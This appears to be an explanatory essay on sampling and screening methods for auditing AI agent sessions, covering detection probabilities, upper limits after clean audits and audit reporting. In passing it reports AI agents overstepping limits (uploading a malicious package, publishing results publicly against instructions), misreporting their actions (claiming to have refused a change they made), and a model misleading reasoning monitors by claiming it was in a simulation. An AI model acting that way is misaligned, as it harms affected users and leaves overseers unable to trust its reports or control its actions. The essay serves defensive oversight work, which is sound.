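The IRS divides its audits between returns with high risk scores and returns chosen at random, and an AI provider can do much the same with a two-stage review. An automated screen that takes little compute first sorts all sessions into flagged and unflagged groups. Reviewers then closely read some sessions from each group, usually a large share of the flagged ones and a small share of the rest.

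### Dividing a fixed budget

Each group is a stratum with its own number of harmful records D_h, sampling fraction f_h and reviewer sensitivity s_h, where h labels the stratum. Reviewers miss every harmful record in a stratum with probability (1 − f_h s_h)^(D_h). If the auditor draws from each stratum separately, these probabilities multiply, and the detection probability is one minus their product. For two strata:

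Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f₁s₁)^D₁ × (1 − f₂s₂)^D₂

Suppose a provider has a million sessions, and its screen flags 1% of them (10,000) and catches 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewers can read 10,000 sessions closely and recognise 90% of the harmful sessions they read. The table gives the detection probability in three cases: ten harmful sessions of which the screen flags eight, a single harmful session that the screen has an 80% chance of flagging, and ten harmful sessions of a kind the screen never flags.

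| Flagged sessions read | Unflagged sessions read | Ten harmful, eight flagged | One harmful, 80% likely to be flagged | Ten harmful, none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | Over 99.9% | 72% | 0% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 36% | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 15% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 9,900 (as in a simple random sample) | 8.6% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

If the screen works as assumed, reviewing flagged sessions is a far better use of the budget than reviewing unflagged ones. One flagged session in 1,250 is harmful, compared with one unflagged session in 495,000, so a flagged session is about 400 times as likely to be harmful. Even if the screen caught only 10% of harmful sessions, a flagged session would still be 11 times as likely to be harmful.

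The effect of reading unflagged sessions on the chance of detection depends on D, the number of harmful sessions. Moving half the budget to unflagged sessions lowers that chance by less than one percentage point when there are ten harmful sessions that the screen mostly flags, but halves it when there is only one.

In return, the auditor gets only a small chance of finding any of ten misuse sessions that the screen never flags. Random reading does much better when the screen misses many sessions. If the screen overlooks a kind of misuse that occurs in 1,000 sessions, reading 1,000 random unflagged sessions gives about a 60% chance of finding a case, and reading 5,000 gives a 99% chance.

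An auditor who has read every flagged session and has money left over can also lower the screen's threshold. Suppose the lower threshold would flag 2% of sessions and catch 90% of the harmful ones. Reading all 20,000 flagged sessions would raise the chance of finding a single harmful session from 72% to 81%. Reading 10,000 random unflagged sessions instead of the 10,000 newly flagged ones would raise it only to 72.2%.

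Strata can also come from a simple rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can change. When an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, a separate agent approves or denies it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

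Harm inside the sandbox has no chance of being detected unless somebody reads some of the 9,280 actions there, and a random 5% sample would be 464 actions. An auditor should also sample the 713 approvals, at a higher rate, because actions outside the sandbox can do more damage.

### What a good screen can and cannot find

In Anthropic's wide search, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9% of the total, which included all four known incidents. A random sample of the same size would have had about a 13% chance of containing at least one of the seven harmful runs, and about a one in two million chance of containing a run from every incident.

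The first stage did this well because Anthropic already knew to look for signs of internet access. Harm without those signs, such as an agent sabotaging code on an isolated machine, could have gone unnoticed in the 472 million transcripts that Claude did not read. Finding known incidents again is therefore weak evidence of how many unknown ones the first stage would miss.

Anthropic could have checked for missed harmful runs by having Claude read a random sample of the remaining transcripts. Reading another 9.2 million would have doubled the second stage, but the sample would have had a 95% chance of including a harmful run only if the first stage had missed about 150. If the first stage had missed seven, the chance would again have been 13%.

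Closer review can fail as well. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitors.

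A second reviewer is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence from the first, for example by seeing an agent's actions but not its explanations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for mixing methods. Classifiers that use a model's internal signals seemed to detect partly different things from classifiers that read its text, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

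### Reading what the screen did not flag

It is hard to measure how much a screen misses in real traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not yet measure this confidently for its monitor of internal coding agents and would need more targeted tests.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company had by October. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals. The next layers are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI evaluates the system partly by auditing current internal traffic.

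With layers like these, a provider can send a more thorough reviewer a fixed random share of the actions the first layer doesn't flag. If the share is 5% and there are ten unflagged harmful actions, the reviewer has a 40% chance of receiving at least one of them. With 59, the chance is 95%. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the harmful actions it receives, the chance of detecting at least one of the ten falls to 34%, and there must be 74 harmful actions for the chance to reach 95%.

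This assumes that the system draws single actions. Drawing whole runs has the same weakness as drawing whole accounts. If all ten actions belonged to one run, the chance would be only 5%.

Adding a random sample doesn't have to cost much. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small model screens every exchange and sends about 10% to a second model that costs roughly three times as much to run. The first model accounts for about 77% of the total cost because it reads everything. Sending the second model a random 5% of the unflagged exchanges would increase its workload by 45% but the total cost by only about 10%.

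A random sample can also turn up harms that nobody thought to screen for. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that "unknown unknowns" appear only when models are used in the full range of real-world situations. One of its models, designed to work alone for very long periods, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one case in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action alone.

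OpenAI found these failures by monitoring limited internal use, without a random sample. A random sample can start the same process in a larger population, where nobody can watch everything closely. When reviewers find an unfamiliar kind of harm, the provider can update the screen to detect it and search all the traffic for more. But reviewers of random sessions need to answer an open question, such as whether anything in the session could lead to serious harm. If they work from the screen's checklist, they will tend to miss the same things it does.

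### Importance sampling and its weights

Most screens produce a score, which contains more information than a flag. An auditor can use importance sampling, giving each session a chance of selection that rises with its score. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies this method to a model's inputs, testing more of those most likely to produce the behaviour of interest. With ordinary sampling, it may take about a million of a model's responses to measure something that happens once in 100,000, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Both papers sample what a model might do, but importance sampling also works for stored sessions.

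As with any uneven sample, the auditor gives each harmful session found a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The estimate of D is then right on average, as long as the auditor knows every session's chance of selection, none is zero, and the reviewers make no errors. Under these conditions, poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Suppose instead that 1,000 of the same million sessions are harmful, the screen flags 800 of them, and reviewers make no errors. The reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged sessions and 8,000 of the 990,000 others. Each harmful session they find counts as 5 if it was flagged and about 124 if it was not. The estimate of D has a standard error of about 170. A simple random sample of 10,000 sessions would have a standard error of about 310, and would need about 35,000 sessions to match the stratified sample.

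Nearly all the remaining error comes from the unflagged group, where reviewers find only 1.6 harmful sessions on average. The estimate of how much the screen catches depends heavily on this small number:

| Harmful sessions found among 8,000 unflagged | Estimated number the screen missed | Estimated share it caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 124 | 87% |
| 2 | 248 | 76% |
| 3 | 371 | 68% |

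The true share is 80%. About one time in five, reviewers would find no harmful sessions in the unflagged group, so the screen would appear to have missed none.

False alarms receive the same weights as true cases. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of the 8,000 sessions, those 80 mistakes would count as nearly 10,000 harmful sessions, ten times the true total. An expert should confirm every case from a thinly sampled group before the auditor includes it in the estimate.

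An auditor who wants to find at least one case should read the highest-scoring sessions first. To estimate D as precisely as possible, the auditor should instead make each session's chance of selection proportional to the square root of the probability that it is harmful. Making it proportional to the probability itself would leave too few readings for low-scoring sessions, where each case found carries a large weight. In the example, flagged sessions are about 400 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, so the auditor should draw them at about 20 times the rate. With 10,000 readings, the auditor would read about 1,700 flagged sessions and 8,300 unflagged ones.

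Real scores will sometimes be badly wrong, so the auditor should also set a minimum chance of selection for every case. With a minimum of 0.1%, no single case can count as more than 1,000 cases.

OpenAI has a sampling method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes it as combining logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. A logistic classifier is a simple statistical model that turns numbers into a probability, and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

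Methods of this type usually work in rounds. A reasoning model labels a batch of conversations, the classifier learns from the labels, and its scores determine which conversations the reasoning model reads next. This concentrates the compute-heavy reading on the conversations most likely to contain harm. But if the first batch contains only familiar kinds of harm, later rounds will tend to find more of the same. Auditors should therefore add some randomly chosen conversations in every round. To estimate a rate from the results, they also have to record each conversation's chance of selection.

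### If software can read everything

Many providers can now afford to screen all their traffic automatically. Activation probes add very little computation because they reuse signals that the model computes while it answers. By adding probes, Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation used by their two-stage system to about an eighth, and the new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents similar probes that detect reward hacking in real time.

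For harms that a provider already knows how to recognise, screening every session is much more likely to find a rare case than reviewing a random sample. If there is one harmful session, a screen with 80% sensitivity has an 80% chance of flagging it, while a perfect reviewer who reads a random 1% of sessions has a 1% chance of finding it. The provider still needs a random sample to check whether the screen's sensitivity is really 80%.

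Sampling also allows closer reading than anyone could afford for all the traffic. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face involved about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage would have cost nearly $3 billion. METR was reconstructing a complicated event, so routine review should be far cheaper, but a provider that screens everything will still have to read most of it quickly. Even METR's expensive analysis had weaknesses. The investigators warned that one of the models they used often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

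Hall and Thompson conclude from their own tests that AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is, but don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. For rare harms, even measuring how common they are is difficult with a screen alone. If a screen has a sensitivity of s and a false-positive rate of a, and it flags a share q of all sessions, the base rate is:

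p = (q − a) / (s − a)

If a screen with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.5% of sessions, then 2% of sessions are harmful. If the false-positive rate were really 5.1%, the estimate would still be about 1.9%. But if only one session in 10,000 is harmful, the screen flags 5.0075% of sessions, compared with 5% if none were harmful, and the same 0.1-point error in the false-positive rate would hide the harm completely. To get a usable estimate, reviewers have to check a sample of the flagged sessions and a sample of the unflagged ones.

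### What full screening asks of users

In a random audit of 1% of a million sessions, people read 10,000 sessions and the other 990,000 go unexamined. If the provider instead uses a screen that flags 0.05%, software reads all million sessions and people read 500. Adding 1,000 random unflagged sessions to check the screen raises the number people read to 1,500. Many users would probably prefer this combination to the random audit, since a stranger reading about someone's illness is more intrusive than a program scoring the text.

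Full screening covers every user, and the provider can change what it looks for. A provider under pressure from a government could rewrite the screen's instructions to find every user who had criticised that government. Reading a random 1% of sessions would miss most of them. A promise to look only for certain serious harms therefore matters much more under full screening than under random sampling, and an outside auditor should be able to check that the provider has kept it.

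A broader search for unknown harms can also require software to infer more about people. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to interpret "subtle human signals" in users' reactions and find cases where a model served someone badly without the person noticing. Software that does this has to draw conclusions about the users themselves, including the great majority who have done nothing harmful, whereas a classifier for nuclear weapons questions can mostly ignore who is asking and how they feel.

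Full screening has one privacy advantage, because it lets the provider store less text. A screen can score a session while the model is answering, and the provider then needs to keep only the score. A random audit requires the provider to keep the text until someone has read it. To check what the screen missed, the provider would also have to keep the full text of a small random share of the unflagged sessions, but it could delete the rest quickly.

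## Reporting what a clean audit shows

An auditor who reads 10,000 random sessions and finds nothing harmful has learned that harm is uncommon, but can't conclude that it is absent. Some surgeons made a similar mistake during the boom in keyhole surgery, when they claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that a complication missing from one series of patients can still happen to the next patient, and gave a simple formula for how large the risk might be.

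### The upper limit after finding nothing

The formula is the rule of three in reverse. If a share p of sessions is harmful, n random sessions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 sessions, the exact limit is 299.5 per million and the rule of three gives 300. The rule is less accurate for small samples, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for n above 30. For a sample of 30, it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

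A clean sample of 10,000 therefore still allows about 300 harmful sessions per million. If the provider handled 100 million sessions in the period, that is 30,000 harmful ones. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, and much lower rates fit a clean result better:

| True rate per million sessions | Chance that 10,000 random sessions are all harmless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
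| 300 | 5% |
| 460 | 1% |

If reviewers recognise only a share s of harmful sessions, the upper limit rises to about 3/(n × s). When s is 60%, the limit is 500 per million instead of 300. The auditor should use a cautiously low value of s, because a small test with planted cases measures it only roughly. A clean audit gives no upper limit for a kind of harm that reviewers never recognise.

In practice, a "clean" audit is usually one where reviewers flagged some sessions and someone then cleared them. Vets who survey herds for disease work the same way. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that these surveys usually assume no false positives, because investigators follow up every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out.

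When the auditor can't follow up on flags, they can set a maximum number of flags instead. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes such a method by Cameron and Baldock. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 sessions with 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ten flags or fewer, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 1,000 per million. If the auditor had checked the flags and cleared them all, that upper limit would be 375 per million.

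### Thirty transcripts out of 378

In Anthropic's review of its contractors' chats, staff read a random 30 of the roughly 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. If D of the 378 were harmful, the chance that all of them were among the 348 unread transcripts is a product of D fractions:

348/378 × 347/377 × 346/376 × …

With 34 harmful transcripts, the chance of a clean audit is 5.2%, and with 35 it is 4.8%. So at 95% confidence, up to 34 of the 378 transcripts, or 9%, could be harmful. If the readers recognised only 80% of harmful transcripts, the limit would be 43.

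The limit also depends on what counts as harmful. If staff had counted even one of the 30 as harmful, for instance because it had possible dual uses, the limit would have been 54.

The limit covers only transcripts the AI model had flagged, so harmful ones the model missed are outside the 378. It also counts transcripts rather than people, and one person could have written all 34. It doesn't cover what contractors did outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that a few of them exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

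### What a reader believed beforehand

Few readers would think it likely that 34 of these transcripts were harmful, since the contractors' job was to write alarming prompts. Bayes' theorem shows how such a prior belief should combine with a clean result. Let b be the chance, before the audit, that the harm is present, and c the audit's detection probability. After a clean audit, the chance that the harm is present is:

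b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody carried out a dangerous project in four sessions last quarter. The auditor reads 1% of all sessions with 80% sensitivity and finds nothing. The detection probability was 1 − 0.992^4, or 3.2%, so the reader's estimate should fall only to 9.7%, even if the auditor read tens of thousands of sessions. An audit with a 95% detection probability would have lowered it to 0.6%. Halving the original estimate would take a detection probability of about 53%.

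Meletis and colleagues also describe weighing the cost of surveillance against the expected cost of missing an infection. If the four-session project would do $1 billion of damage, and detection would come early enough to prevent it, this audit is worth about $3.2 million. That could easily justify the expense, even though we learn so little from a clean result.

Prior beliefs matter just as much when estimating how high a rate might be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably expect the new one to be similar. Winkler and colleagues start from a belief centred on 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk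 is below 0.75%, and get an upper limit of 0.11%.

An AI auditor might have earlier evidence equivalent to finding one harmful session in a million. Another 10,000 clean sessions would lower the expected rate only from 1 to 0.99 per million. Someone who started out treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would get an upper limit of about 300 per million from the same 10,000 sessions. An auditor should therefore publish the detection probability so that readers can apply their own prior beliefs.

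Winkler and colleagues show that using the upper limit everywhere can be unsafe. In their example, a newborn girl was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, her estimated chance of having the disorder was under 2%. With a realistic rate based on expert advice, it was 5.3%. An auditor who assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate will likewise take a real warning too lightly.

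### Stopping early and checking often

The 5% error rate holds only if the auditor doesn't keep reading until the result looks good. Suppose an auditor plans to read 6,000 sessions and, if all are harmless, claim that the rate of harm is below 500 per million. If the true rate is exactly 500 per million, the auditor will wrongly make the claim 5% of the time.

An auditor who finds a harmful session may decide to read more. With one harmful session, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions falls below 500 per million once the auditor has read about 9,500 sessions. With two, three or four harmful sessions, this takes about 12,600, 15,500 or 18,300 sessions, respectively. The auditor could have kept the error rate at 5% by choosing any one of these sample sizes beforehand. But an auditor who tries each in turn, stopping once the limit is below 500 per million, will wrongly claim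 that the rate is below 500 per million about 12% of the time. With ordinary tests, an auditor who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a wrong result.

Drawing a new sample after a bad one is worse, because each new sample is another chance to get a clean result. If 300 in every million sessions are dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has a 5% chance of coming out clean, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such samples will. A provider can make this mistake in good faith by auditing ten products and publicising only the clean result.

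If every session read so far has been harmless, the auditor can check the results early, stop at any point, and report the limit 3/n, where n is the number of sessions read. This is valid as long as a single harmful session would have ruled out any such claim.

Anytime-valid methods let the auditor check the results or stop at any point, and their error rates still hold. One way to build such a method is to have the auditor start with an imaginary $1 and bet, session by session, against the claim that the rate is 500 per million or more. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so an auditor who reaches $20 can reject the claim. In one version, each harmless session multiplies the auditor's money by about 1.0004 and each harmful one divides it by five. The auditor then reaches $20 after about 7,500 sessions if all are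 harmless, compared with 6,000 under the fixed plan. Each harmful session adds about 4,000 more to read, but the audit remains valid.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives upper and lower limits on the number of harmful records. These limits hold at every sample size at once and narrow to the exact number as the auditor reads the whole population. The auditor supplies a starting guess about that number, and the limits remain valid even if the guess is bad, though they become wider. If the guess treats every number as equally likely, the upper limit for the 378 transcripts would be 70 instead of 34, because the method also has to cover every other result the audit might have produced.

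Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use such bets when auditors choose each test case based on earlier results. They test two opposing claims, that the system has no weak spot and that the auditor's search will find one. In one experiment they examined an AI system that extracts information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In some tests the method needed only about 20 cases to reach a conclusion.

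A pass means only that this auditor's search didn't find a weak spot. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had one. They prove that no anytime-valid test can reliably confirm a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. Their experiments looked for weak spots covering at least 5% of cases, so the small numbers of cases don't apply to harm that occurs once in a million sessions.

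### What an audit report should state

In a letter to Anthropic in September 2026, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained what period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether it could affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from transcripts its first search had missed. Outsiders could have spotted that gap more easily if Anthropic had clearly stated what the search covered.

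The table lists what readers need to judge a clean audit. It also shows which items correspond to disclosures that GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended in 2026 for companies that monitor their internal AI agents.

| What to state | What it tells the reader | Counterpart in GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Population and exclusions | Which use the result applies to | Share of outputs monitored, by type of deployment |
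| Record type | What reviewers could see | None |
| Selection method | Whether every record had a known chance of selection | None |
| Sample size (n) | The upper limit for a perfect reviewer | None |
| Measured sensitivity | How far to raise that limit | Share of synthetic attacks sent to human review, share of those that reviewers escalate, and how realistic the attacks are |
| Smallest D the audit would probably have found | Whether the harm was common enough to detect | None |
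| Assumed concentration | How the detection probability changes if the work is in fewer records | None |
| Delay | Whether detection would have come in time | Time between an attack and its detection |

GovAI lists no equivalent for several items because it considers software that reads everything it covers, so there is no sample to describe. It asks for more detail on sensitivity than a single figure. If monitors flag 95% of synthetic attacks, later filters pass on 80% of those, and human reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive, the overall sensitivity is only 68%. GovAI found that Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a human.

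The report should also give the audit's coverage as a number. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it expanded monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents, which could mean 55% or 99%. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a survey of sheep and goats for a viral disease, handles coverage better. It excludes the areas of Georgia and Armenia where nobody took samples, and limits its conclusions to the areas sampled.

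The type of record audited matters because some damage doesn't show in a transcript. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on office tasks and compared the databases before and after each run. Models from one family made a change that needed approval while saying they had refused to make it. Someone reading only the transcript would have graded those runs as safe. Damage was also intermittent. Among 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once, a single run was clean 80% of the time, so one clean record is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves.

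The auditor should settle some of these items before drawing the sample. Meletis and colleagues list four for animal disease: what counts as a case, the population, the period, and the prevalence that the survey is designed to detect. For AI audits, it makes sense to add the sample size and the stopping rule.

A statement for an invented audit might read:

> This audit looked for attempts to break into computer systems without the owner's permission in 3.8 million sessions with the company's coding agent between 1 July and 30 September. It excludes about 200,000 sessions whose records customers hold. The auditor fixed the sample size in advance and used a random number generator to draw 38,000 sessions (1%), giving each session the same chance of selection. An outside firm repeated the draw. Reviewers read every selected session in full but did not inspect the systems that the agent had worked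 on. They read half the sessions within nine days of the activity and the rest within three weeks. They flagged 212 sessions, and a security specialist cleared all of them. The reviewers recognised 45 of 60 planted cases, so their sensitivity could be as low as 63%. At that level, the audit had a 95% chance of detecting break-in attempts if at least 475 sessions contained them, or 125 per million. It had a 22% chance of detecting a project spread over 40 sessions and a 2.5% chance of detecting one confined to four. The auditor found no break-in attempts, which is good evidence that they were not widespread, but a small number could easily have gone undetected.
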